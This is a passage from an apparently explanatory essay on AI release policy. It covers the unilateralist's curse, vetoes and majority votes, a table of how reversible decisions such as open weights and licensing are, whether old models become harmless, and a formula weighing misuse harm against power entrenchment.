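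Real developers' errors aren't fully independent. If they all rely on the same safety tests, adding developers raises the risk less, but a fault in the tests can mislead all of them at once. Developers also have commercial reasons to release models or keep them closed, which the calculation leaves out.

Vetoes cause the opposite problem. If releasing a tool is worth +1 and any of five reviewers can block it, there is a 58% chance that at least one of them blocks it by mistake. Bostrom and colleagues mention the UN Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can block a resolution. A licensing system that needed approval from several agencies would therefore withhold too many good tools, just as independent developers release too many bad ones, because one party's mistake is enough to decide the outcome.

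A majority vote helps in both cases. With five people and the same errors, it cuts the chance of a mistake from 58% to about 3%. People who can't hold a vote can set themselves a higher standard. Under one set of assumptions, each of four people able to act should do so only if the action seems worth at least 1, rather than anything above zero. Scientists have also coordinated voluntarily. In 1974, a large group of American microbiologists agreed to stop recombinant DNA research, which combines genes from different organisms, until a conference the following year had set safety guidelines.

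National laws solve less of the problem for AI. Bostrom and colleagues point out that even if everyone obeys their own country's laws, the country that views an action most favorably will probably allow it. An American ban on publishing a model, for example, wouldn't bind a Chinese developer.

*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, a reply to the idea, relies on Bostrom and colleagues' own concession that much of what people now recognise as progress came from individuals whom most of their contemporaries opposed. Their example is Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers about the Vietnam War although most people with access to them presumably thought he shouldn't. Bostrom and colleagues answer that successes may be easier to remember than failures, and that people in the past may have deferred too much to authority, in which case some rashness would have helped. The history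 is also poor evidence about tools that could cause a catastrophe, because a society that suffered one might not survive to record it.

### How reversible each decision is

Other decisions besides publishing weights are also hard to reverse. The table lists six decisions, ordered roughly from easiest to hardest to reverse.

| Decision | What people can undo | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Hosted access | The provider can close an account or the whole service within hours | Attack code, designs and other answers that users have saved |
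| Staged release | Every stage before the one that hands over the weights | Saved answers, and any copy that leaked |
| Licensing regime | A legislature can repeal it | The lead of companies that had licences, and the absence of those that never started |
| Surveillance powers | A legislature can repeal them | Recordings that officials have already made, and anything they did with them to stay in power |
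| Open weights | The developer can withhold later versions | Every downloaded copy |
| Published methods | Nothing | The knowledge, which gets cheaper to use |

Methods are at the bottom because weights stay as they are, while a published method lets people build better models as computers improve.

The two rows about governments could easily belong elsewhere in the table. A country with independent courts and fair elections can end a surveillance programme, but a ruler who uses the programme to arrest the opposition may make it harder to reverse than any release of weights.

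Governments also keep some influence after a release. Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls can still work after developers lose control of the weights, but only at the right chokepoints. Hardware may be one.

### Whether an old release becomes harmless

Nobody can delete a published model, but it may become harmless as defences improve. An old model that writes attack code is useless against a browser whose developers have fixed every flaw it can find. Suppose that in the two-period example, an offence-dominant tool released immediately would do harm worth 100 in each period, but better defences prevent 80% of the second period's harm. Total harm then falls from 200 to 120, and releasing now is worth 20 − 12 = 8, almost as much as waiting.

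How quickly harm fades depends on the defenders. It could last years for volunteer projects with long repair backlogs, and longer for medical equipment that nobody can update.

An old model can also become redundant while still being capable of harm. If a stronger open model comes out, deleting the old one would no longer protect anybody, but only because attackers could use the stronger one instead.

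In a short forum post, *You can't patch yesterday's AI*, Mcmurchie (2026) argues that some capabilities will be just as deadly in 2035 as they are today, and gives biology as the main example. This is plausible for a model that can already help someone make a dangerous virus. Stronger models don't make that virus less contagious, though better defences could eventually contain it. Old models can also become more dangerous as people find better ways to remove their safeguards or train them further on newly published data.

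### Estimates that would decide a case

Because publishing weights is irreversible, developers have a good reason to try hosted access first, and to count what they could learn as a benefit of waiting. Irreversibility doesn't show that release is wrong, and it doesn't support a delay in which nobody learns anything or builds any defences.

In the two-period example with full learning and no rival, waiting is better if

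ph − (1 + p)b > qc

Here p is the chance that the tool is offence-dominant, h is the harm it would then do, and b is the benefit of release in each period. The chance of entrenchment that waiting adds is q, and c is its cost. People who disagree about a particular tool could try to agree on these estimates:

- **The benefit of release (b).** This should include only what users gain beyond hosted access, such as privacy or protection against being cut off.
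- **The chance and size of the harm (p and h).** Outside testers should estimate these after tampering with the model as an attacker would.
- **What the wait will teach.** The developer should say in advance which test it will run, when it will finish, and which results would lead to a release.
- **The time until somebody else publishes an equal model.** If that is six months, a plan that needs two years of waiting won't work.
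- **The added chance of entrenchment (q) and its cost (c).** These depend on who controls the tool, how much power it gives them, and whether courts or voters could take it away.

The last estimate is the hardest to make, and it matters most when both dangers are catastrophic. The ordinary benefits of release then hardly affect the choice, which depends on whether ph is larger than qc. According to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), Seger told MIT Technology Review in October 2026 that the clearest argument for open models is preventing a mass concentration of power. The 2023 paper also counted spreading control as a benefit, so her remark doesn't mean she has changed her mind about the dangers of release.

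A model that specialises in designing viruses is a fairly easy case for delaying release. The possible harm is enormous, few people need their own copy, and its owner can't use it to run a country. A general model that could replace most of a government's staff is a much harder case, because keeping it private might give its owner power that nobody could later take away.
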